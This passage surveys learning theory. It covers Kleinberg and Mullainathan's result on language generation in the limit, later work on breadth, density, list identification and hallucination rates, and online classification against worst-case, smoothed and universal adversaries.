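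$$\exists G\ \forall L \in C\ \forall\, t \text{ a text for } L\ \exists n\ \forall m \ge n:\ G(t|m) \in L \setminus \{t_1, \dots, t_m\}$$

The quantifiers are the same as in Gold's definition, and the adversary has the same freedom. Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are correct. All the languages must be infinite, because otherwise the learner would run out of new strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every countable class of infinite languages has a learner that generates it in the limit on every text. A class is countable if one can list its members as $L_1, L_2, \dots$, which is possible whenever each member has a finite description. The theorem therefore covers the class of infinite regular languages, which no learner can identify, and every other family of infinite languages defined by grammars or programs.

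### The general algorithm

A learner can fail if it borrows from identification by enumeration and generates from the first language on the list that is *consistent* with the data, meaning that the language contains every string seen so far. For example, if $\mathbb{Z}$ comes first and the target is $R_0$, then $\mathbb{Z}$ always stays consistent with the data, and the learner may output negative numbers forever.

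A safer plan is to output only unseen strings that belong to every consistent language. This works for the sets $R_i$, but other classes may have no such strings. One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples contains every set that consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, …, and finitely many arbitrary extra numbers. Any finite sample might consist entirely of extras, so no unseen number is certain to belong to the target. The learner can still succeed with a method specific to this class, which takes the two largest numbers seen, $i < j$, and outputs $j + (j - i)$. Because there are only finitely many extras, the two largest numbers will eventually both come from the progression, and from then on so will the output.

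The general algorithm also takes risks that eventually pay off. Let $S_t$ be the set of strings seen by step $t$. A language $L_n$ is *critical* at step $t$ if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that precedes it on the list:

$$S_t \subseteq L_n, \quad\text{and}\quad L_n \subseteq L_i \text{ for every } i < n \text{ with } S_t \subseteq L_i$$

At step $t$ the learner examines $L_1, \dots, L_t$, finds the critical language with the highest index, and outputs the first string of that language that has not yet appeared in the text.

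Suppose the target first appears on the list as $L_z$. If an earlier language lacks a string of the target, that string eventually appears in the text and rules the language out. Only finitely many languages come before $L_z$, so after some point every earlier language still consistent with the text contains $L_z$, and $L_z$ is critical from then on.

By definition, each critical language lies inside all the critical languages before it. Once $L_z$ is critical and $t$ is at least $z$, the learner therefore chooses either $L_z$ or a later language inside it, so the output belongs to the target.

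The learner never needs to know which critical language is the target. If the list is $\mathbb{Z}, R_0, R_1, R_2, \dots$ and the target is $\mathbb{Z}$, the learner moves to a new $R_i$ whenever a new lowest negative number appears in the text. It never settles on one language, but all its outputs are integers and therefore correct.

Checking whether one infinite language is contained in another could take forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by comparing only the first $m$ possible strings and raising $m$ until the algorithm finds a new string. The algorithm then needs only membership queries, which are questions of the form "does $L_i$ contain this string?" As $m$ grows, a language that looked critical may turn out not to be, but this can change the algorithm's choice at most $t-1$ times within step $t$, so the search always ends.

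### How many examples the learner needs

For a finite class, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fixed number of examples is always enough for generation. Let $m^*$ be the largest finite number of strings that any group of languages in the class has in common. After $m^*+1$ different strings, the languages still consistent with the data share more than $m^*$ strings, so they must share infinitely many, and the learner can safely output any of these. Identification has no such bound, even when the only candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. In that case, a generator can output even-length strings without seeing any data.

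For infinite classes, Charikar and Pabbaraju proved a weaker guarantee in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The number of different strings the learner needs may depend on the target, but not on the order in which the adversary presents them. This follows from applying the bound for finite classes to longer and longer initial parts of the list. Let $m_n$ be the value of $m^*$ for the first $n$ languages. After seeing $s$ different strings, the learner picks the largest $n \le s$ for which $m_n < s$, and outputs a string that all the consistent languages among the first $n$ share. Once $s$ is at least $z$ and exceeds $m_z$, these languages include the target, so the output is correct.

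This learner needs the numbers $m_n$, and no finite number of membership queries can determine whether two languages share finitely or infinitely many strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no algorithm using only membership queries can provide their guarantee, even for classes of two languages. A learner that can provide it still cannot determine when its outputs have become reliable, because the number of strings it needs depends on the unknown target.

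Random sampling helps generation more than it helps identification. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the strings are drawn independently from a distribution on the target, every countable class has a learner whose chance of producing a bad output falls exponentially with the sample size. Identification can achieve any such rate only if the class has tell-tales. Neither rate determines in advance how large a sample the learner needs.

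### The price in breadth

A learner can generate in the limit while using only a tiny part of the language. For example, let $D_k$ contain the numbers from 1 to $k$ and all the powers of ten, and take the class $\mathbb{N}, D_1, D_2, D_3, \dots$, listed in that order. Suppose the target is $\mathbb{N}$ and the text is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … When the text has reached 57, the highest-indexed critical language is $D_{57}$, and its first unseen member is 100. After its first output, which is 2, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm produces only powers of ten, so it outputs just seven of the first million positive integers.

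Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this tension. Early on, the learner may generate from a language that is too large, and they compare its invalid outputs to the *hallucinations* of language models, which are plausible but false statements. Later it generates from smaller and smaller languages, much as some generative models produce only a few kinds of output, a failure known as *mode collapse*. They left open whether every successful learner must make this trade-off.

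The answer depends on how much breadth one demands. Suppose that after each item the learner outputs the set of strings it could generate. It has *exact breadth* if, from some point on, this set always contains exactly the unseen strings of the target. Kalavasis and colleagues first showed that this is as hard as identification for a large family of generators, including any that produce text one word or symbol at a time, as language models do. In a later paper they extended the result to all generators, so a countable class allows exact breadth only if every language in it has a tell-tale.

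The proof adapts Gold's adversary. If $L$ has no tell-tale, the adversary presents strings from a smaller language in the class until the learner's set exactly matches the unseen part of that language, which makes the set too small for $L$. The adversary then shows the next missing string of $L$ and moves on to another smaller language that fits the data. The learner therefore fails either on one of the smaller languages or on $L$.

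The same argument applies to any property that a generator can't have for two languages at once. One example is scoring strictly better on the target language than on every other language in the class, whether the score is the rate of invalid output or *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A learner can guarantee even this modest fit only if the class is identifiable.

*Approximate breadth* allows the learner to miss finitely many strings. Exact breadth is impossible for the class that contains $\mathbb{N}$ and, for each $i$, the set of all positive integers except $i$, because $\mathbb{N}$ has no tell-tale. But the learner can achieve approximate breadth by offering every unseen number except the smallest. If the target lacks $i$, then $i$ eventually becomes the smallest unseen number and the learner's set is exactly right. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the learner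 always misses one number.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that approximate breadth is possible exactly when each language $L$ in the class has a weak form of tell-tale. This is a finite subset of $L$ such that any smaller language in the class that lies within $L$ and contains the subset is missing only finitely many strings of $L$. The regular languages fail even this condition. If the learner's set must also eventually stop changing, approximate breadth again requires ordinary tell-tales. In the example with one missing number, the learner's set never stops changing when the target is $\mathbb{N}$.

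Negative examples remove the trade-off. Kalavasis and colleagues show that exact breadth is possible for every countable class if the data also include strings labelled as outside the language. They suggest that human feedback after a language model's main training could help for the same reason.

### Half of the language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could cover a fixed fraction of the target. They fix an order of the strings and measure the *lower density* of everything that the learner ever outputs in the target $K$:

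$$\liminf_{N \to \infty}\ \frac{\text{number of the first } N \text{ strings of } K \text{ that the learner ever outputs}}{N}$$

A lower density of 1/4, for example, means that for every large $N$ the learner eventually outputs at least about a quarter of the first $N$ strings. On the text 1, 1, 2, 2, …, the learner that produced powers of ten has a lower density of zero.

No learner can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows the target. If the adversary always presents the first string that neither side has used, it takes at least half of the first $N$ strings before the learner can output them. Kleinberg and Wei first proved that a lower density of 1/8 is possible for every countable class. Later in 2025, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, they raised the guarantee to 1/2.

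A simple rule achieves 1/2 for the class $\mathbb{N}, D_1, D_2, \dots$ Whenever a new number that isn't a power of ten appears in the text, the learner guesses the smallest positive integer that neither it nor the adversary has used. Otherwise it outputs the smallest unused power of ten. If the target is $D_k$, at most $k$ numbers can trigger a guess, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the learner guesses infinitely often and gains a number for each one the adversary takes, except for the rare powers of ten.

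Kleinberg and Wei's general method also returns to larger candidate languages infinitely often, but goes beyond the target only finitely often. A learner that has to name a language at each step, instead of a string, can't completely avoid narrow choices. In the same example, the adversary can show only the numbers up to $k$ and powers of ten until the learner names some set inside $D_k$, and then move on to $k+1$. Kleinberg and Wei prove that some learner names the exact target infinitely often in every class, but that in some classes any valid learner must also keep naming languages with density close to zero.

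The guarantee of 1/2 depends on the order of the strings. If someone reordered the positive integers so that every second one was a power of ten, the powers of ten alone would have density 1/2. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) describes the order as specifying which strings count as early or important. For a real language, that judgement has to come from outside the mathematics.

Density also ignores when the learner produces a string. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows a fixed share of the outputs to repeat earlier strings. However small this share is, the learner can then reach a density of 1 on a complete text with a vanishing share of errors. For instance, it can use one output in a hundred to copy the text. It falls further behind but eventually copies every string, so it covers the whole language mostly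 by repeating what it has read.

### Several guesses at once

Another way to ask less is to keep identification as the goal but allow more than one guess. In Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, the learner outputs $k$ guesses after each item. It succeeds if, from some time on, every list of $k$ guesses includes a correct one.

Two guesses are enough for the class containing $\mathbb{Z}$ and the sets $R_i$. The learner always guesses $\mathbb{Z}$, and its other guess is the smallest $R_i$ that fits the data. Two guesses are also enough for the class containing $\mathbb{Z}$ and all the sets that lack exactly one integer. The learner again guesses $\mathbb{Z}$, and its other guess is the set that lacks only the first integer, in some fixed order, that has not yet appeared.

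If the class also contains every set that lacks two integers, two guesses are no longer enough. The adversary begins a text for $\mathbb{Z}$ and waits until the learner includes $\mathbb{Z}$ among its guesses. It then withholds some unseen integer $i$ until the learner guesses $\mathbb{Z} \setminus \{i\}$. If the learner has dropped $\mathbb{Z}$ by then, the adversary returns to its text for $\mathbb{Z}$. Otherwise, it also withholds another unseen integer $j$ until the learner guesses $\mathbb{Z} \setminus \{i,j\}$. This leaves only one guess for $\mathbb{Z}$ and $\mathbb{Z} \setminus \{i\}$, so the learner has dropped at least one of them, and the adversary returns to the text for a set the learner has dropped. Repeating this forever produces a text for $\mathbb{Z}$, or for one particular $\mathbb{Z} \setminus \{i\}$, on which both guesses are wrong infinitely often.

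Charikar and colleagues turn this pattern into an exact condition, a nested version of the tell-tale. With two guesses, each language $L$ needs a finite part $T$ such that every smaller language in the class that contains $T$ has an ordinary tell-tale. In general, let $\Psi(L, 1)$ mean that $L$ has an ordinary tell-tale, and for $k > 1$ define

$$\Psi(L, k):\ \text{some finite } T \subseteq L \text{ is such that every } L' \in C \text{ with } T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L \text{ satisfies } \Psi(L', k-1)$$

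A learner with $k$ guesses can identify a countable class exactly when $\Psi(L,k)$ holds for every language $L$ in it. Equivalently, the class splits into $k$ parts, each identifiable with one guess. To identify the whole class, the learner runs one identifier for each part and lists their guesses.

Lists don't offer the same gain in ordinary classification, where a learner with $k$ candidate rules can test them on fresh labelled data and keep the best. A text, by contrast, contains no negative examples, so the learner may never discover that a guess is too large.

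Generation is possible for many more classes than learning with any fixed number of guesses. Charikar and colleagues show that $k$ guesses are too few for the class of all sets that lack at most $k$ integers. The regular languages include a copy of this class for every $k$, so no fixed number of guesses is enough for them, but a single learner can generate from every infinite regular language.

### Tolerating invalid output

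Real language models never stop making mistakes altogether. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a learner make infinitely many errors as long as they are rare enough. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to $t$ at which the output is invalid, the learner has a hallucination rate of at most $\beta$ when

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \le \beta$$

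This doesn't help with countable classes, since some learner already succeeds on them with finitely many errors, but it matters for uncountable classes, which are too large to list. For example, divide the positive integers into consecutive blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the class of all sets that lack at most one number from each block. An adversary can make the learner's first output from each block the missing number. The learner must then keep moving to new blocks or repeat a wrong answer, so it makes infinitely many errors.

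The learner's share of wrong outputs can still tend to zero. The learner picks a long block of numbers that the text hasn't reached and outputs them one by one, skipping any that the text shows in the meantime. At most one output from each block is wrong, and each block is longer than the last.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every rate $\beta$ above zero, some class allows that rate but no lower one. They also show that for some classes, the learner can be kept from ever producing a correct string. With the class of all infinite sets of positive integers, for example, the adversary can avoid every number the learner has already output. The numbers it does present then form an infinite set that contains none of the learner's outputs.

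Accepting more errors does not always allow more breadth. For every density $\alpha$ up to 1/2 and every rate $\beta$ above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues find a class where a learner can achieve both, but where no learner achieves a lower rate at any density, or a higher density at any rate. No one has found a general way to tell which uncountable classes are generatable. Such a test would have to be unusual, because *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives examples of two generatable classes whose union no learner can generate.

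### Whether this explains language models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that to explain why learning to produce a language is feasible at all, "we do not fundamentally require any empirical regularities". Their theorem supports them against anyone who thinks that Gold's result makes this learning impossible without assumptions about probability. They accept that practical methods should exploit statistical patterns, and they don't claim that language models run their algorithm.

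The theorem is much weaker as an explanation of why actual models succeed. A developer stops training after a finite amount of data, and for an infinite class the theorem gives no guarantee about the outputs at any particular time. The proof requires the learner to have reached the target language on its list, and at step $t$ the learner examines only the first $t$ languages. If the list orders all possible grammars by length, a 1,000-bit grammar could have more than $10^{300}$ others ahead of it. Johnson's distinction between success in the limit and success after a realistic amount of data applies here too.

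A learner that produces valid strings of its own choosing may also be useless to people who want answers to their own questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly address this by adding *prompts*, strings with which the output must begin. Their theorem still holds if every language in the class contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt, but the fixed bound for finite classes does not. In their example, two languages share all the strings that begin with *a*. Of the strings that begin with *b*, one language contains only those of odd length and the other only those of even length. An adversary can show any number of strings that begin with *a* and then give the prompt *b*, so the learner has to guess whether its output should have odd or even length.

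The theorem also assumes that the text is truthful and complete. The algorithm discards any language that lacks a string in the data, so a single false string would make it discard the target permanently. The proof that the target eventually becomes critical also requires the text to include the strings that rule out earlier languages on the list. The text used to train a language model contains errors and leaves out most of what people could say.

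## The case for limiting the adversary

Gold's adversary controls the data completely. The fifth approach keeps the learner's task the same but reduces this control, usually by letting the adversary choose only a probability distribution, from which the item is drawn at random. Researchers have developed the idea most fully for prediction with labels, where they can count how many mistakes each degree of control causes.

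In each round of *online classification*, the learner receives an instance, such as an email, predicts whether its label is 1 or 0, and then sees the correct label. Unlike a learner that reads a text, it therefore finds out after every prediction whether it was wrong. The learner knows a class of classifiers, which are rules that label every possible instance. We assume for now that one of them is always right.

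### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

A class *shatters* a set of instances if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a classifier that gives those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. When the instances are independent draws from one unknown distribution, as in PAC learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

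The *Littlestone dimension* plays the same role when an adversary picks each instance after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. Its definition uses binary trees with an instance at each node and two branches below it, labeled 0 and 1. The class shatters a tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with some classifier in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, and it equals the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee.

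An adversary can force that many mistakes by working down the tree from the top. At each node, it presents the instance there, declares the learner's prediction wrong and follows the branch for the other label. Littlestone's learner never makes more mistakes than this. For each label, it considers the classifiers that would remain if that label were correct, and it predicts the label whose remaining classifiers have the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have the full dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the new instance would give a shattered tree of depth $d+1$. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

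The class of classifiers that assign the label 1 to at most $k$ instances has Littlestone dimension $k$. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived", because even very simple classes have infinite Littlestone dimension.

### Thresholds on the unit interval

A threshold classifier labels a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as 1 if $x \ge a$ and as 0 otherwise. For example, $x$ might be a temperature and $a$ the unknown point at which a machine starts to fail. The class of all thresholds has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single number but no pair $x < y$, because no threshold labels $x$ as 1 and $y$ as 0.

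An adversary can nevertheless make a learner wrong in every round. It presents 1/2 and gives the label the learner did not predict. If the label is 1, the threshold is at most 1/2 and the next instance is 1/4. If the label is 0, the next instance is 3/4. Each round halves the interval of remaining thresholds but never empties it, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Now suppose that the numbers are independent uniform draws. A learner can predict 1 only for numbers at least as large as one it has already seen labelled 1. It then errs only when a number has label 1 and is smaller than every earlier number with that label. The $k$-th number with label 1 is the smallest so far with probability $1/k$, so after $n$ rounds

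$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\le\; 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n \;\le\; 1 + \ln n$$

In a million rounds, this learner makes about 14 mistakes on average, whereas the bisecting adversary forces a million. But the adversary needs great precision, because after 50 rounds it has to place its next number inside an interval shorter than $10^{-15}$.

### Smoothed adversaries

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* to explain why the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm, runs quickly in practice even though it takes exponential time on some inputs. In their model, an adversary picks the input and random noise then changes it slightly. In 2011, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari placed a similar limit on the adversary in online learning by requiring it to choose each instance's distribution from a restricted set. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*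 (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) settled a question that this work had left open.

A distribution $\mu$ is *$\sigma$-smooth*, for some $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, if it never gives a set more than $1/\sigma$ times the set's probability under the uniform distribution $U$:

$$\mu(A) \le \frac{U(A)}{\sigma} \quad \text{for every set } A$$

If $\sigma = 1$, the adversary can only use the uniform distribution. If $\sigma = 0.01$, it can confine the next instance to a set only if that set makes up at least 1% of the space. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the adversary regains its full power. An *adaptive* adversary sees all earlier instances and predictions before it chooses the next distribution, while an *oblivious* one must fix all its distributions in advance.

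Real labels may contain errors, so that no classifier in the class is always right. Researchers then measure *regret*, the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best classifier in the class would have made on the same data. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, because its average excess error then tends to zero.

Suppose that $\sigma = 1/1000$ and the class consists of thresholds. The adversary can bisect for about ten rounds, until the interval of possible thresholds is about 1/1000 long. When the interval has shrunk to half that length, at most half of the instances land inside it, then at most a quarter after the next halving, and so on. Each further mistake therefore takes about twice as long to force as the last, so the rest of a million rounds yields only about 20 more. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning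 for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) proves that such an adversary can force regret of order $\log(T/\sigma)$, which agrees with the estimate of about 30 mistakes here.

For any class of VC dimension $d$, Haghtalab and colleagues give a learner whose expected regret against an adaptive $\sigma$-smooth adversary is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{T d \ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}} + d \ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}\right)$$

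where $\tilde O$ hides constants and very slowly growing factors. They also find classes for which no learner can do much better. The Littlestone dimension has disappeared from the bound. For any fixed $\sigma$ above zero, a finite VC dimension is enough, just as it is for independent samples.

### Hiding the adversary's choices among random ones

An adaptive adversary can make each instance depend on all the earlier ones, but the usual proofs for random data require independence. Haghtalab and colleagues recover independence with a *coupling*, which generates the adversary's instances together with a larger collection of independent uniform ones, so that the larger collection almost certainly contains all of the adversary's.

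In the simplest case, the adversary draws uniformly from a set $S$ that makes up a fraction $\sigma$ of the space. Suppose we draw $k$ instances uniformly from the whole space. If any land in $S$, we pick one of those at random as the adversary's instance, which is then uniformly distributed over $S$. If none do, which happens with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, we draw the adversary's instance from $S$ separately.

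The adversary may choose a new $S$ in the next round based on everything that has happened so far. But the next $k$ uniform draws have the same distribution whatever $S$ is, so they are independent of the past. The argument extends to every smooth distribution, because each is a mixture of uniform distributions on sets of at least this size. Over $T$ rounds, the chance that any of the adversary's instances lies outside the uniform collection is at most $T(1-\sigma)^k$. If $\sigma = 0.01$ and $T$ is a million, 1,840 draws per round bring this chance below 1%.

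The learner can now replace the infinite class with a finite *cover*, a set of classifiers such that every classifier in the class nearly agrees with one of them. For thresholds, two million equally spaced ones are enough. A threshold disagrees with the nearest one in the cover only on numbers between the two, so the replacement makes a large difference only if many of the adversary's million numbers fall in one gap between neighbouring thresholds in the cover. Each gap contains about 920 of the 1.84 billion uniform numbers on average, and it is very unlikely that any gap contains many more than a thousand. The adversary's numbers are almost certainly among the uniform ones, so it is also very unlikely that many more than a thousand of them fall in one gap.

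To predict, the learner runs Hedge on the cover. Hedge gives every classifier a weight, lowers the weights of those that err, and follows a classifier chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. Its regret on $N$ classifiers is of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, or about 3,800 for two million thresholds and a million rounds. The clusters add about a thousand, which brings the total to about half a per cent of the rounds.

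### Computing time and the base measure

This learner is practical for thresholds but not for richer classes. A cover with precision $\varepsilon$ can need as many as $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ classifiers, which is more than $10^{66}$ if $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. The regret depends only on the logarithm of this number, but Hedge has to update a weight for every classifier in every round.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) develops learners that call a subroutine to find the best classifier for a given data set instead of listing a cover. This saves time but can make the bounds more sensitive to $\sigma$. One bound in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022), for the easier case where the labels are smooth too, is of order $T^{2/3}\sigma^{-1/3}\log(T/\sigma)$, so it grows more than tenfold when $\sigma$ is a thousand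 times smaller.

Any other *base measure* can replace the uniform distribution in the definition of smoothness, provided the learner knows that measure. Hiding the base measure from the learner helps the adversary a great deal. For example, suppose there are a million rounds and $\sigma = 1/2$. Before the first round, the adversary tosses a coin for each of a thousand labels and computes the thousand corresponding bisecting numbers. The base measure puts half its weight on one harmless number and divides the other half equally among the bisecting numbers.

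In each round, the adversary presents the next bisecting number with probability 1/1000 and the harmless one otherwise. No number gets more than twice its base weight, so the adversary is 1/2-smooth. But the learner has to guess the labels of about a thousand numbers, and it gets about 500 wrong. A learner that knew the base measure would know the thousand numbers in advance. Thresholds can label them in only 1,001 ways, so it could always predict with the majority of the labellings still possible and make fewer than ten mistakes.

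*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) uses a construction of this kind to show that, up to logarithmic factors, regret of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ is the best a learner can guarantee without knowing the base measure. The learner can still succeed, but its regret grows with $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$ rather than with the logarithm of $1/\sigma$.

### Which limits are enough

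Smoothness is one way to restrict an adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe let the adversary choose from any set $\mathcal U$ of distributions and ask when learning is possible, meaning that some learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$. Their answer depends on *disagreement regions*, the sets of instances that two classifiers in the class label differently. For an oblivious adversary and a class of finite VC dimension, learning is possible exactly when, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a limit to the depth of a binary tree whose nodes are disagreement regions that some distribution in $\mathcal U$ gives a probability of at least $\varepsilon$.

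With thresholds, the disagreement regions are intervals. A $\sigma$-smooth adversary can assign probability $\varepsilon$ to an interval only if the interval's length is at least $\varepsilon\sigma$, so it can keep halving the interval only about $\log_2(1/(\varepsilon\sigma))$ times, or about 17 times if $\sigma$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An adversary that may put all its weight on one number can keep halving the interval forever.

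The condition for learning against an adaptive adversary is more complicated. It depends on the parts of disagreement regions from which the adversary can still force $k$ more difficult rounds. Learning is possible exactly when $k$ is bounded for every $\varepsilon$, even if the VC dimension is infinite. For some classes of VC dimension 1, there is a set $\mathcal U$ that is learnable against oblivious adversaries but not against adaptive ones.

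The difference disappears for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an instance and compare the total with a threshold. A set $\mathcal U$ is learnable for them exactly when thresholds are learnable after projecting the instances onto any single direction. A single learner also succeeds for every such $\mathcal U$ without being given $\mathcal U$. Blanchard and Kpotufe say that linear classifiers allow efficient versions of their general procedures, which are too slow to run.

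Their results cover many distributions that are not smooth. They require only that $\mu(B) \le \rho(\mu_0(B))$ for some base measure $\mu_0$ and some function $\rho$ that tends to 0 as its argument does. Against oblivious adversaries, this only has to hold when $B$ is a disagreement region. The Cantor distribution, for example, puts all its weight on the set left by removing the middle third of $[0,1]$, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. This set has length zero, so the distribution isn't $\sigma$-smooth for any $\sigma$. But it gives an interval of length $\ell$ a probability of at most about $\ell^{0.63}$, so an adversary who uses it can't keep drawing points from ever shorter intervals.

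*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) instead relaxes the benchmark, so the learner no longer has to compete with the best classifier in the class.

### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, argues that anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, and may rely on that assumption alone instead of choosing a limit in advance. A learning rule is *optimistically universal* if it succeeds on every process on which any rule succeeds. If such a rule fails, every other rule would have failed too.

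A *process* is a random source of instances $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which may depend on one another in any way. Hanneke doesn't restrict the class of targets, apart from a technical condition that leaves out extremely irregular functions. A rule succeeds on a process if, for every target, its long-run share of mistakes tends to zero with probability one. He compares three settings:

- In *inductive* learning, the labels stop after some number of examples, and the learner's classifier then stays fixed.
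- In *self-adaptive* learning, the labels also stop, but the learner goes on adjusting its classifier as it reads further instances.
- In *online* learning, the learner sees the correct label after every prediction.

Inductive and self-adaptive learning are possible on exactly the same processes. The condition is that for all sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ with no instance common to all of them,

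$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{\#\{t \le n : X_t \in A_k\}}{n}\right] = 0$$

The process must not keep spending a fixed share of its time in ever more remote regions. All stationary processes satisfy this condition. The process 1, 2, 3, … violates it, because it eventually stays inside each of the sets $A_k = \{k, k+1, \dots\}$. No rule could learn every target on it, since a target can give each new number a label unrelated to the earlier ones.

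Hanneke constructs an optimistically universal rule for self-adaptive learning. He also proves that no such rule exists for inductive learning when the instances form a continuum, such as the real numbers. Each process that meets the condition still has a successful inductive rule, but no single rule succeeds for all of them. He notes that few commonly used methods adapt to unlabelled test data.

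Online learning is possible on more processes. One such process presents the number 1 once, 2 twice, 3 four times, and so on, doubling each time. It violates the condition, but an online learner that memorises labels makes at most one mistake per number, and so at most 20 in the first million rounds. Hanneke left the online case open. He later offered $5,000 for settling whether a universal rule exists and $1,000 for settling whether a condition he had proposed describes the learnable processes.

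Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered yes to both questions. A process is learnable exactly when, for every division of the space into countably many cells, the number of different cells it visits grows more slowly than $T$. This condition is necessary because a target might label each cell by a coin toss, and the learner would then be wrong on half of all first visits on average.

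Blanchard's universal rule is a small change to nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest earlier instance. Plain nearest-neighbour prediction fails on some learnable processes because one misleading instance can be the closest neighbour again and again. The universal rule discards each instance after using it twice.

The result changes when the learner knows that the target belongs to a smaller class. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) shows that for thresholds, every process has a rule that succeeds on it, but no single rule succeeds on every process. Thresholds can label the first $T$ instances in at most $T+1$ ways. A learner that knows the sequence of instances in advance can therefore predict with the majority of the labellings that remain and make at most $\log_2(T+1)$ mistakes, or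 fewer than 20 in a million rounds. But for any given rule, a random path down an infinite Littlestone tree produces a process on which it fails.

The gain therefore comes from knowing the source, as it did for Horning's and Clark's learners. The class of all functions has a universal rule but thresholds do not, because every process counts as learnable for thresholds, including those produced by a bisecting adversary, and a universal rule would have to handle far more processes. Blanchard and Kpotufe's universal learner for linear classifiers has an easier task, because they call a set of distributions learnable only if one rule can handle every adversary that uses that set.

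### Letting the bound depend on the source or the target

A PAC guarantee covers all distributions at once, and the distribution for which it is tight may change with the sample size. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue that this is too pessimistic, because in practice the source stays the same while the developer collects more data. They keep the examples independent and measure how fast the expected error falls, using rates whose constants may depend on the distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues later applied this kind of rate to identification.

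For a class with at least three classifiers, the best achievable error rate is exponential, of order $e^{-n}$, or linear, of order $1/n$, or else the error tends to zero but no rate holds for every distribution. Finite classes have the exponential rate, thresholds on the real line have the linear rate, and the class of all measurable functions is an example of the third case.

Thresholds restricted to whole numbers show how the source affects the learning rate. Suppose the learner sets its threshold at the smallest number it has seen labelled 1. Its error is zero once it has seen the smallest number that has label 1 and positive probability. If that number has probability $p$, the chance that it is still missing after $n$ examples falls exponentially in $n$, as it did for the number 2 with the languages $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. But a guarantee for all distributions must cover cases where $p$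 is as small as $1/n$, so it can give only the linear rate.

A class has the exponential rate when it has no Littlestone tree of infinite depth, which is a weaker requirement than a finite Littlestone dimension. For example, whole-number thresholds have trees of every finite depth but none of infinite depth, because once the adversary labels some number $b$ with a 1, only $b$ thresholds remain. The linear rate applies to classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite *VCL tree*, a variant in which each node at level $k$ holds $k$ instances and has a branch for every way of labelling them.

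Some classes with the exponential rate aren't PAC learnable. For example, suppose the whole numbers are divided into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every classifier that uses the label 1 only within a single block. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the first example labeled 1 identifies the block, leaving only finitely many classifiers.

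Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, lets the mistake bound depend on the target. Nature fixes the target $h$ before the first round, and the learner must make at most $m(h)$ mistakes whatever instances arrive. Lu calls this *non-uniform online learning* and proves that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$, each with a finite Littlestone dimension $d_n$.

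The successful learner runs a copy of Littlestone's learner for each $H_n$. The score of each copy is $n$ plus the number of mistakes it would have made so far, and the learner follows the copy with the lowest score. If the target is in $H_k$, the score of the $k$-th copy never exceeds $k + d_k$. The learner therefore follows only the first $k + d_k$ copies, and it drops each after at most that many mistakes. In total, it makes at most about $(k+d_k)^2$ mistakes.

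The class of thresholds at fractions is learnable in this sense, because each fraction can form a class of its own, but the class of all real thresholds is not. If one divides the interval into countably many sets, Baire's theorem implies that at least one is dense in some smaller interval, and the adversary can bisect there to any depth.

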